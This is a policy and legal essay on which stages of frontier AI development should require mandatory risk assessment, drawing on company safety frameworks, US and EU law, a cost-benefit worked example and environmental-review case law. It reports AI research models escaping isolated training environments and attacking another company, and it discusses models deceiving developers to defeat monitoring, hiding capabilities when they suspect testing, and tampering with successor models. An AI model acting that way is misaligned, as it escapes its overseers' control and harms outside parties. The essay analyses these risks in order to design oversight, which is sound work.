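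The framework also provides for lighter evaluations at trigger points, as expected under the Code. OpenAI gives two examples of triggers: the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. OpenAI does not specify an amount of compute or a stage of training. The second trigger also depends on someone noticing the kind of change that a scheduled evaluation is supposed to find.

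After releasing its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on them. It can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but if the next release were delayed, the old report would stay in place even though the model's risks might have changed.

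In the document, OpenAI reasonably treats the result of one round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompting may bring out more. If that is right, testing must continue after release. A developer that took the same view of training would also test before giving a model new tools.

### OpenAI's voluntary rules for training and internal use

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at two levels of model capability. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

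The second rule covers unreleased research models, which the state laws' release deadlines do not. Its weakness is that a developer learns of a dangerous ability by testing a model that already has it. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it described Astra as the first model to do so. So OpenAI had not given that designation to the research model that attacked Hugging Face in July, and the rule did not officially require the development safeguards that model turned out to need.

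These voluntary rules may also be harder to enforce. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and it describes its separate Preparedness Framework as covering practices that can go beyond legal requirements. On a plain reading, California can penalise OpenAI for breaching the Frontier Governance Framework, but not necessarily for breaching the Preparedness Framework. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that advertised a safeguard and secretly dropped it could still be liable. No court has ruled on either point.

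In September 2026, while its most capable models were on hold after the second escape, OpenAI moved its proposed trigger for assessment into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal OpenAI was still working towards.

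The word "continuing" leaves some doubt about whether the guidelines cover new runs. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, read them as covering the start of a run as well. If the document is due only before a run continues, the developer could begin with no written argument that the run is safe, even though agents can escape in the early weeks of training with tools.

The procedure requires a safety document covering how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company confines and monitors the model. A colleague from outside the work then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time. The company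 is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw undermines the safety document. According to 卜, OpenAI was still introducing these measures inside the company.

This procedure keeps a right to refuse, in the terms of *Peterson*, because a single senior reviewer can stop the run. But the reviewers work for the company that has paid for it. The dissent report partly remedies this, since someone must argue against going ahead. OpenAI also wants its internal oversight bodies to see the documents and auditors to have enough access to check them. A regulator could adopt much of this procedure instead of designing its own.

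In November, OpenAI set out safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's document, describes three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by staff outside that environment, and release to the public. Each review covers both the model and the safeguards around it.

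The move to staff use is the more interesting of the two because no law sets a date for it. Once staff can use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model beforehand for behaviour such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model would act, and checks how easily its monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Before public release, it runs more tests, brings in outside evaluators for the most capable models, and looks again at the alerts from the period of staff use.

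The review before staff use comes before a real but reversible loss of control. It would not have prevented the July attack, which happened in the research stage. For that stage, 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust its training methods to prevent harm on their own. It also gives the scale of research as a reason for caution, since research can involve larger setups than the public ever uses. In one mathematics project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together. A review held only before staff use would come after an experiment of that size.

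### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to decide when a model needed a full assessment by how much it had changed. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required one when a model had used at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last model assessed, or when six months of later improvements had built up. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if the model needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready.

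The February 2026 version dropped that promise for the competitive reasons described earlier. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition is hard for outsiders to check, and a company in a close race can honestly say it is not leading. In return, Anthropic promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

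Because the new reports are due on set dates, they can cover a model that only staff use, which a rule tied to release would miss. But under the old trigger, a bad result could stop training. The new reports commit the company to less, although they give outsiders more to read. As with OpenAI, the legal position depends on which document is involved, because Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its scaling policy voluntary.

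Google DeepMind bases its triggers on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the framework also requires this review before large-scale internal deployment, since such a model could do much of its harm inside the company. Evaluations during development are meant to give warning before a model reaches a level, but the duty to write the safety case depends on those evaluations detecting the capability in time.

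### Coverage at each stage

The table lists the legal deadlines beside the main company promises. Dates in brackets show the start of duties not yet in force.

| Stage | Binding law | Company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | EU: notice within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. New York and Illinois: disclosure statement about the company (January 2027) | OpenAI: no fixed assessment |
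| Pretraining | EU: lighter evaluations at points the developer chooses, if it follows the Code and plans to sell the model in the EU | OpenAI: assessment "may" take place, and safeguards are due if the model reaches Critical. Google DeepMind: early-warning evaluations |
| Reinforcement learning | EU: as for pretraining | OpenAI: safety documentation before continuing a run, which it is still introducing |
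| Testing inside the company | No deadline before a test | OpenAI: isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | California: summary of any assessment every three months, and whatever review the developer's own framework promises. New York: the same (January 2027) | OpenAI: safety review before staff use. Google DeepMind: safety case review before large-scale use of some models |
| Partner access | States: no report if the main purpose is development or evaluation | Varies with the purpose of the access |
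| Release as a service or as weights | California: report by release. New York: the same (January 2027). Illinois: report before release (January 2028). EU: full assessment before release and report by release | OpenAI: safety review. Google DeepMind: safety case review for models at a critical level |
| After release | EU: continued assessment and updated reports. Illinois: annual audit (January 2028) | OpenAI: check every six months on whether to update reports. Anthropic: risk report every three to six months |

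Release is the only stage at which both American and European law require a developer to account for its assessment of a particular model. European law also covers pretraining and reinforcement learning, but only for models intended for the market. In the United States, assessment during those two stages depends on what each company has promised. For internal deployment, state law mostly requires companies to report on whatever they have promised to do.

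At least at OpenAI, neither the law nor company rules require a risk assessment before the company begins pretraining or runs a dangerous test on an unreleased model. The company does file some information for pretraining.

Suppose OpenAI repeated its July test in January 2027 with a research model meant only for its own staff. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would require no report on the model, because no third party would have access to it. OpenAI would need a disclosure statement in New York if it developed or ran the model there, but the statement would not have to mention the test. OpenAI could argue that EU law excluded the work as research. The company's own rules would now require it to keep the model off the internet and monitor it, which is an improvement on July, but they would not require a separate assessment of the test.

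If the model escaped anyway, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to tell California. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking out of an isolated network may or may not count as deception. If it does, OpenAI has 15 days to report it. If it does not, but OpenAI had assessed the risk, the state might first learn of the escape from a quarterly summary.

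## At which stages should AI risk assessment be mandatory?

Proposals for mandatory assessment differ mainly in what would trigger it: external release, use by the developer's own staff, the start of a large training run, or reaching a set level of capability at any stage. Several of the people below support more than one trigger. Some people oppose any mandate.

### Before external release

Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, wants the United States to check every frontier model before the public can use it. Its memo, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), proposes keeping any model that fails the review off the market. Currently, developers can submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body with a budget of $15 million, but can stop whenever they like.

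Release is a convenient trigger for mandatory assessment because it is a single public event and the assessors have a finished model to test. Sexton's best argument is about fairness, since officials already block models and a statutory review would make them apply the same test to everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government responded to it very differently. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why.

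Sexton leaves open who should run the review. CAISI could use classified information easily, but government agencies can be slow, and a president could abuse the power to block a release. Licensed private auditors would be further from politics, but the developers would pay them. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model even during development. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide, before launch, whether to block the model.

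The obvious objection to tying review to release is that it would not have covered the research model behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Sexton does not discuss the attack, although the memo came out a month later. Sexton does call for safety evaluations throughout development, which partly answers the objection, but the decision that binds the developer would still come at release.

The memo's comparisons with drugs and nuclear plants support requiring assessment earlier. An American drug company must submit its plans to the regulator before first testing a new drug on people, and a nuclear operator needs permission before it starts building a plant. The comparison with cars is poor because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

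### Before internal deployment

METR argued for an earlier check in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can steal a model that only staff use, staff can misuse it, and the model can act against its developer's wishes. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described two further dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A model that does AI research could tamper with its successors, and the few people who control such a model could gain great power before outsiders knew it existed. Both organisations mostly offered recommendations, and a legal duty is one way to carry them out.

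Their argument is persuasive because a model used by staff has access that it lacks in an isolated test, for example to the company's source code and perhaps to the systems that train the next model. There are also no customers to notice if something goes wrong.

Anthropic has adopted a rule close to this position. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post citing Reuters, reports that he proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Competition may explain the difference, since a long wait puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals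 must wait too.

A waiting period leaves time for an assessment but does not guarantee one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would combine the wait with required risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic already works with some. An embedded evaluator could start assessing on the first day of the wait instead of spending part of it asking for documents.

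Critics can object that nobody knows exactly when internal deployment begins. A researcher who asks a half-trained model to fix a bug has arguably deployed it. Developers also produce many versions of each model, and a full review of every version would halt research or become a formality. Real use reveals faults that tests miss, as OpenAI found with its long-horizon model, so banning all staff use until the review is complete would deprive the assessor of some of the best evidence.

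Making the assessment duty depend on the extent of the model's use would solve both problems. A few people could try the model under close monitoring, but the company would have to complete the full assessment before it let most staff use the model, let the model change company code without review, or used the model to help train another.

### Before large training runs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield argues for requiring assessment at the earliest stage, before a training run begins. The developer would submit a safety case covering the abilities and risks it expects, its security arrangements and its testing plans, and outside assessors could then examine it.

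Belfield would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover them only after training or even after release. By then the model may have done harm or been stolen. Training compute is a substitute that everyone can measure in advance. Regulating by compute also keeps the burden small because, in Belfield's account, only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and each does one or two a year.

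A developer can do much of a risk assessment before the final training run, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It can decide how much risk is tolerable, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It can then work out which test results would signal that risk and which safeguards each result would require. Only the measurements and the search for unexpected dangers have to wait for the finished model. Under the framework, a developer that cannot achieve the required safeguards puts development on hold.

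This is advice to developers, not a draft law, although Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the tolerable level of risk, as they do in aviation. For a company in a hurry, the advantage is that the assessment delays the model less, because most of the paperwork is finished before training starts.

Critics mainly object that an assessor cannot test a model that does not exist, and that compute is becoming a worse guide to which models matter. Belfield had already conceded that the proposal would be much less compelling if progress came from better algorithms instead of larger training runs, and on 4 December 2026 Anthropic provided evidence that this is happening. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese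 trade report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

There may be exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more compute. A lower threshold would also cover many of the rest for now. But each improvement in algorithms lets developers reach the same ability with less compute, so any fixed threshold will need regular revision.

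A better reply to the first objection is that some risks of a training run depend on the building and the network, which an assessor can inspect without knowing what the model will be able to do. Anthropic evidently thought there was something worth fixing before a run, since it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend).

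### When a model crosses a capability threshold

Two OpenAI essays from November 2026 propose tying safety duties to a model's progress instead of its stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better, and researchers also express it as pretraining loss. Developers would promise not to go below agreed limits until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better tools for monitoring it.

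OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman generalised the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each further capability threshold. The essays describe standards that companies would share, so the assessment would be mandatory only if a government turned those standards into law.

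A threshold covers models that the other triggers miss, such as a research model that nobody plans to release or a released model that later training has made much stronger. If the threshold is based on pretraining loss, developers can track the loss during the run and stop at the limit, instead of finding out afterwards that the finished model has passed it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed limit, because it does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before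 the more capable o3.

Developers could also adjust their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If the limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the disagreement is partly about what those other measurements should be. Kaplan suggests tracking the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements would cover reinforcement learning, but a developer would again have to train the model before taking them. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level would leave a margin in case a developer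 discovers late that a model has crossed it, but nobody has yet proposed a number. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. Without them, Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, has some grounds for saying that the principles are a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

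### The case against any mandate

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long argued that innovators should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that those technologies will do serious harm. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he feared that mandatory algorithmic audits would become long and slow, as NEPA reviews had.

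Opponents can add that a model's danger depends on who uses it and what defences they face. Laboratory tests reveal little about either, so a government might do better to protect hospitals and power stations and to make developers pay for harm they cause.

These are good arguments against a slow or pointless review. The appeal to liability is weaker, because a company can be too small to pay for a catastrophe and payment does not retrieve stolen data or revive the dead. Opponents of mandates also need to explain why developers would do enough assessment voluntarily when outsiders bear most of the harm. A simple calculation helps show how much this matters.

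### A worked example

Whether an assessment is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous models it catches, how much of the harm the developer can still prevent, and what the assessment costs when the model was safe all along:

Net gain = p·s·r·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models the assessment catches, and r is the share of the harm still avoidable at that point. L is the loss a dangerous model would cause. The second term is the loss from false alarms, where f is how often the assessment wrongly stops a safe model and B is the benefit society loses as a result. The cost of the assessment itself is c.

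The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Let p = 0.02, L = 1,000, f = 0.05, B = 100 and c = 1. False alarms then cost 4.9 on average and the assessment costs 1, so the assessment is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5.9 of harm on average. The table compares three assessment dates, first for a case where most harm follows release and then for one where most of it can occur during training.

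| Assessment | s | r, harm mostly after release | Net gain | r, harm mostly during training | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 1 | −1.9 | 1 | −1.9 |
| Before internal use | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 0.3 | −2.3 |
| Before release | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 | −4.3 |

In the first case, the middle date is best because the assessor knows much more than before training and the developer can still prevent nearly all the harm. The assessment before release catches more of the dangerous models, but by then half the harm can no longer be prevented.

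In the second case the ranking reverses. The early assessment comes first, even though it catches only one dangerous model in five, because the later ones mostly come after the harm has happened. But all three results are negative, so on these numbers the best policy is no assessment. If the loss is 2,000 instead of 1,000, the early assessment gains 2.1, the middle one gains 1.3 and the late one loses 2.7. Early harm therefore favours assessing early rather than late, but whether to assess at all also depends on the size of the loss.

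The formula also assumes that an alarm stops the model altogether. Before training, a developer can often respond with stronger confinement instead. If the resulting loss is 10 rather than the whole benefit of 100, the loss from false alarms is only about 0.5, and the early assessment gains about 2.5 in either case, provided the confinement works. An early assessment is much easier to justify if it usually makes the run safer rather than cancelling it.

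Opponents of a mandate can reach their own conclusion by changing the inputs. The gain before internal use falls from 4.9 to zero if a safe model is worth 200 instead of 100, or if the chance of danger is about 1.1% instead of 2%. Much of the dispute over mandates is about such numbers, and nobody has good estimates of them.

By the same arithmetic, a developer might skip an assessment that society would want. Suppose the company would bear a tenth of the loss but all the cost of false alarms. Assessment before internal use would then spare the company only 1.08 of harm and leave it 4.8 worse off overall. A company could reach this result without being reckless if it counted only its own gains and losses.

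### How much can assessors find out at each stage?

The values of s in the example are guesses, and the order of the first two dates depends on them. If an alarm stops the model, an assessment before training must catch about 30% of dangerous models to break even.

Developers can often extrapolate a large model's scores on standard tests from those of smaller models, and Kaplan notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Predicting a particular ability is much harder. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

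OpenAI's own figures give this sweeping claim some support. As thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them therefore came almost entirely from later training, and an assessor with only a forecast of the pretraining score would have missed most of the difference between the two models. A low s is reasonable for any assessment before training that tries to predict what the model will do. It is too pessimistic for an inspection of the network and the shutdown system, because strong confinement protects outsiders whether or not anyone has predicted which model is dangerous.

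Later assessments have a different weakness. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models often suspect they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model would behave in ordinary use, although it does not prove that the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

This affects some tests more than others. If a model writes a working attack on a test server, it has that ability whether or not it recognized the test. If it declines to attack, the assessor learns less, since the model might act differently on a real network or be hiding what it can do. So s is probably higher for dangerous skills that a model displays openly than for deception.

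If s falls to 0.5 before release and 0.4 before internal use, again using invented numbers and assuming most harm occurs after release, the assessment before release loses 0.9 and the one before internal use gains 1.3. Moving an assessment to a later stage therefore does not reliably make it more informative. A limited trial with real work may add more information than another month of formal evaluations, because it gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

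### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the general argument for delay in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a natural area that a developer could build on now or later, when people would know more about its value. Building could not be undone, but leaving the land alone kept both choices open. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should count the loss of the option to preserve the land against building now, even if he is indifferent to risk. Economists call the value of keeping that option quasi-option value.

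Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 200 and a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 30. Publishing now is worth 27 minus 20, or 7 on average, so a simple rule would favour it. But if a few months of study would show whether the model is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 25, waiting is worth 22.5 on average, because the company would publish only if the model was safe. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only 2.5 and the company should publish at once.

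Delay is therefore valuable only if we learn something during it. This weakens the case for delaying a training run for a long time, because much of the information about a model comes from training it. The economist A. Myrick Freeman made a similar point about land in 1984, arguing that if the way to learn about a development is to begin it, the value of learning can be a reason to begin.

For AI, the argument favours proceeding with steps the developer can reverse and waiting before those it cannot. Training in a sealed environment lets the developer learn at low risk. Connecting the model to the internet or publishing its weights commits the developer to a decision it might soon want to reverse. This assumes that the sealed environment is actually sealed, which was not the case on two occasions at OpenAI in 2026.

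### Applying the courts' tests

A regulator could ask the questions from the environmental rulings about each stage of AI development, even though those rulings use no probabilities. No court has done this, and what follows applies the rulings by analogy.

Before pretraining, the developer can still decide not to proceed, so under *Peterson* it could postpone studying effects that nobody can yet know. Under the stricter rule in *Wells*, if the decision to fund and start the run is the principal decision, the developer must assess at that point any effects it can already identify. Those would include theft of the weights and escape from the training environment, but not every skill the model might acquire.

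Reinforcement learning with tools is the stage that most resembles an oil lease under which the government keeps no power to veto drilling. Even Judge Kleinfeld's lenient test from the whaling case would require an assessment before this stage, because an agent that escapes during training can attack another company without any further approval. The developer can switch the agent off, but if it can do so only after the intrusion, it lacks the kind of veto that *Peterson* accepted. Testing a model with its safeguards turned off raises the same problem.

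A small staff trial leaves every alternative open. Once most programmers depend on the model, or the company has announced a launch date to customers and investors, refusal is still possible but unlikely, and the company would count as committed under *Save Tara*. The assessment should therefore come before wide staff use, though a small trial can come first.

What must be assessed before external release depends on how the model is released. A company can withdraw a model it offers as a service, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer refuse access or set conditions. Every question about the model that can be answered must therefore be answered before the weights are published.

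These results differ somewhat from the first case in the worked example, which favoured a single assessment before internal use. The legal tests require some form of assessment at several stages because the developer gives up a different power at each one, but they do not require the same assessment each time.

### One programme-level assessment, then narrower ones

In a practice called tiering, environmental agencies write one broad assessment for a long programme and then a shorter one for each later step, relying on the first and covering only what is new. In 2023 Congress let agencies rely on the broad assessment for five years without reviewing it again, unless substantial new circumstances or information cast doubt on it. For frontier AI, six months would be more sensible.

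The worked example supports tiering, because repeated assessments are worthwhile mainly when each one is narrow. Suppose a developer has already assessed a model before internal use, and a second review before release would catch a further 20% of dangerous models while half the harm was still avoidable, a benefit worth 2. If the second review costs 1 and raises no new false alarms, it gains 1. If it reopens every question and wrongly stops 5% of the safe models that the first review cleared, it loses about 3.7.

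A scheme for a frontier developer might look like this:

| Assessment | Due before | What it examines | What a bad result could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | The first large training run of a new generation | Forecasts from earlier models, tolerable risk, security of the weights, and a list of what nobody knows yet | Whether to train, how large a run, and under what security |
| Confinement | The first use of tools in training, and any test with safeguards off | Isolation, monitoring and shutdown, including attempts to break out | The start date and what the model can reach |
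| Staff use | Use beyond a small, monitored trial | Measured abilities, and behaviour during the trial | Who may use the model, and with what permissions |
| Release as a service | Access for the public | Misuse by customers, and whether the safeguards stop it | The terms of release, or whether to release at all |
| Publication of weights | The first download | Harm the model could do with every safeguard removed | Whether to publish |

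Capability thresholds would apply at all five stages. The programme assessment would state in advance the results the developer expects. If the model did much better than expected on a cybersecurity test during reinforcement learning, the developer would have to stop and revise the confinement assessment before continuing, even if the next scheduled review was two months away. This keeps the most useful part of Pachocki's proposal without depending on a single measure.

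A company that trained three models from one base would write the programme and confinement assessments once each, unless the tools or the network changed. Each model would need its own review before wide use by staff. The assessments would not be entirely new work, because OpenAI already proposes safety documentation for reinforcement learning runs, and the plan that Campos and colleagues recommend would supply much of the programme assessment.

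Tiering can also let a hard question go unanswered. The programme assessment defers it because the facts are not in yet, and the later assessment omits it because the programme assessment has supposedly dealt with it. The programme assessment should therefore assign each open question to a particular later assessment, and the step covered by that assessment should not go ahead until the developer has answered the question or explained to the assessor why it still cannot.

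## When is it illegal to split a project to avoid environmental review?

Unlike tiering, which studies a whole programme in stages, segmentation divides the programme itself, so that nobody studies the whole before it is too late to change it. Developers can do this by building in phases or dividing up the land, as Ghirxi (2023) describes in a University of Malta dissertation on the practice.

Splitting a project can avoid review by keeping each part below the threshold that triggers it. Suppose a law requires an assessment for any quarry of 50 hectares or more. A company that wants to quarry 120 hectares can apply for three quarries of 40, and none will require an assessment. Thresholds can also be qualitative. NEPA requires a full impact statement only when effects are significant, so several parts with minor effects can together cause significant harm without an impact statement.

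Splitting can also make later parts inevitable, even if an agency studies every part. Suppose an agency carefully studies a bridge to an empty island and approves it. A year later, someone proposes houses on the island. The agency studies the houses just as carefully, but it has already paid for a bridge that is useless without them. This is the same commitment problem as in the timing cases, except that the agency made the commitment through a separate project.

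Courts cannot forbid agencies from ever splitting a project, because nearly every project is connected to others. If any connection were enough to require a joint review, an agency would have to study the national road network before rebuilding one junction. Judges have therefore had to decide which connections make separate reviews illegal.

### Highways and independent utility

*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) cites a Federal Highway Administration rule as an example of an agency's own ban on segmentation. Under the rule, a road project must have logical end points ("logical termini") and independent utility, and it must not restrict the alternatives for later projects. A bypass that joins existing highways at both ends has independent utility because it is useful as soon as it opens. If it stopped in a field beside a nature reserve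 instead, it would be useful only if someone extended it, and the only way to extend it might be through the reserve.

End points are harder to identify in a city. In *Coalition on Sensible Transportation v. Dole* (1987), the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate review for widening about 16 miles of Interstate 270 outside Washington. Drivers joined and left the road all along its length, and 45% of the traffic neither began nor ended at the Washington Beltway, so the Beltway was no better an end point than the one the planners had chosen. The court asked whether the wider road would serve a significant purpose even if nobody built a related project. It accepted that each section of a network helps the others, but said that if this were enough to require reviewing them together, "no project could be said to enjoy independent utility".

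In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), the same court let planners who had given up a long subway line study a shorter one by itself. Besides end points, usefulness and alternatives, the court considered whether the short line would irretrievably commit federal money to closely related projects. This last factor addresses the bridge problem, because a part can be useful by itself and still use up the money that would have paid for something else.

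### A logging road and its timber sales

In the Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had split a project in a way that raised both problems. It wanted to sell timber in the Jersey Jack area, a roadless part of an Idaho national forest between two wilderness areas and in a recovery corridor for the endangered gray wolf. Loggers needed a gravel road to reach the trees. The agency assessed the road alone and concluded in February 1981 that it would have no significant impact. By the end of June 1982 it had separately assessed and approved two timber sales, reaching the same conclusion about each. No document covered the road and the sales together, and the agency wrote no full impact statement for any of them.

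The agency had earlier promised a broader study. In its 1974 plan for the whole forest, it said that it would not develop roadless areas until it had written a plan and an impact statement for each area. It wrote ten of these area plans, but Congress replaced the planning system before the agency wrote one for Jersey Jack, so the promised study of that area was never done.

The trial judge could not see "anything more than a decision to build a forest road" and thought that studying the sales as well would require needless speculation. The Ninth Circuit reversed him, holding that the road and the sales were "connected actions", a category in the since-rescinded White House regulations for steps that depend on one another or on a larger plan. The sales could not go ahead without the road, and the agency would not have built the road without the sales. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's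 summary of the ruling, *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the court rejected the complaint about speculation because the sales were definite enough to justify building the road and the agency had already assessed three of them. Judge Wright had answered the Atomic Energy Commission similarly when he compared its claims of ignorance with its forecasts to Congress.

Judge Sneed, who wrote the opinion, also explained why studying the sales later would not be enough. Once the road was built, the agency could recover most of the road's cost only by selling timber, which would give it a reason to approve every sale.

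The plaintiffs also argued that the road would cost more than the timber was worth. The court held that building it was still lawful, because the agency could count benefits other than timber. Counting those benefits could weaken the test for independent utility, since an agency can nearly always list more uses for a road. A better test is whether anyone would build the road for those other uses alone, and in *Thomas* the court was satisfied that nobody would. Three years later the Ninth Circuit found a similar violation where the Forest Service was rebuilding an existing road in Montana and selling timber nearby, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block* (1988).

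### Four upgrades of one pipeline

Separate projects are harder to tell apart when they are all parts of the same pipeline than when one is a road and the other is a timber sale. The D.C. Circuit considered such a pipeline in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). Tennessee Gas Pipeline owned a line carrying gas from western Pennsylvania towards New Jersey, and its eastern half was almost entirely narrow pipe. Between 2010 and 2013, the company added wider pipe alongside the narrow pipe in four projects of about 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles, which together upgraded the whole eastern half.

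The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines, reviewed each project separately. The lawsuit was about the third, the 40-mile Northeast Project. FERC found that this project would have no significant impact and did not consider the other three. During the review, the first project was under construction, and applications for the other two were pending for part of that time. The environmental groups said that the third project had cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four projects together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

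FERC argued that one end point was "no more logical than another". The court replied that by this reasoning, FERC could approve a pipeline one foot at a time. FERC also relied on the Interstate 270 ruling, but cars enter and leave a highway at many points, while the gas on this line entered at one end and flowed through every new section before anyone took it out.

FERC argued that the projects had independent utility because Tennessee Gas had signed separate shipping contracts for the extra capacity from each one. The court was not persuaded, because FERC's own policy required a company to pay for an expansion without help from existing customers. Tennessee Gas therefore needed new contracts for a section of any length, and could have produced them even for one of a hundred yards.

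The company's pricing was better evidence. The company had asked FERC to combine the costs of the first and third projects because the first had made the third so cheap. The figures in the opinion support this. The first project added 350,000 dekatherms of capacity a day (a dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet of gas), or roughly 2,700 for each new mile of pipe. The third added 636,000, or 15,900 per mile. New compressors contributed to the difference, but most of it came from filling gaps that the first project had left. The company had described the projects as interdependent to get a favourable price, and this undermined FERC's claim that they were separate.

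The court put great weight on timing. If the first project had been running for ten years before FERC considered the third, the gap would have supported treating them as independent. Judge Silberman joined the opinion because of this emphasis. Judge Brown agreed only that FERC had failed to study cumulative impacts, meaning a project's effects added to those of others nearby. She saw little point in ruling on segmentation when several of the projects were complete, because FERC could now only write a fuller study of their combined effects. She was right about the remedy, since the court sent the case back to FERC for more analysis after the company had already cut down the trees.

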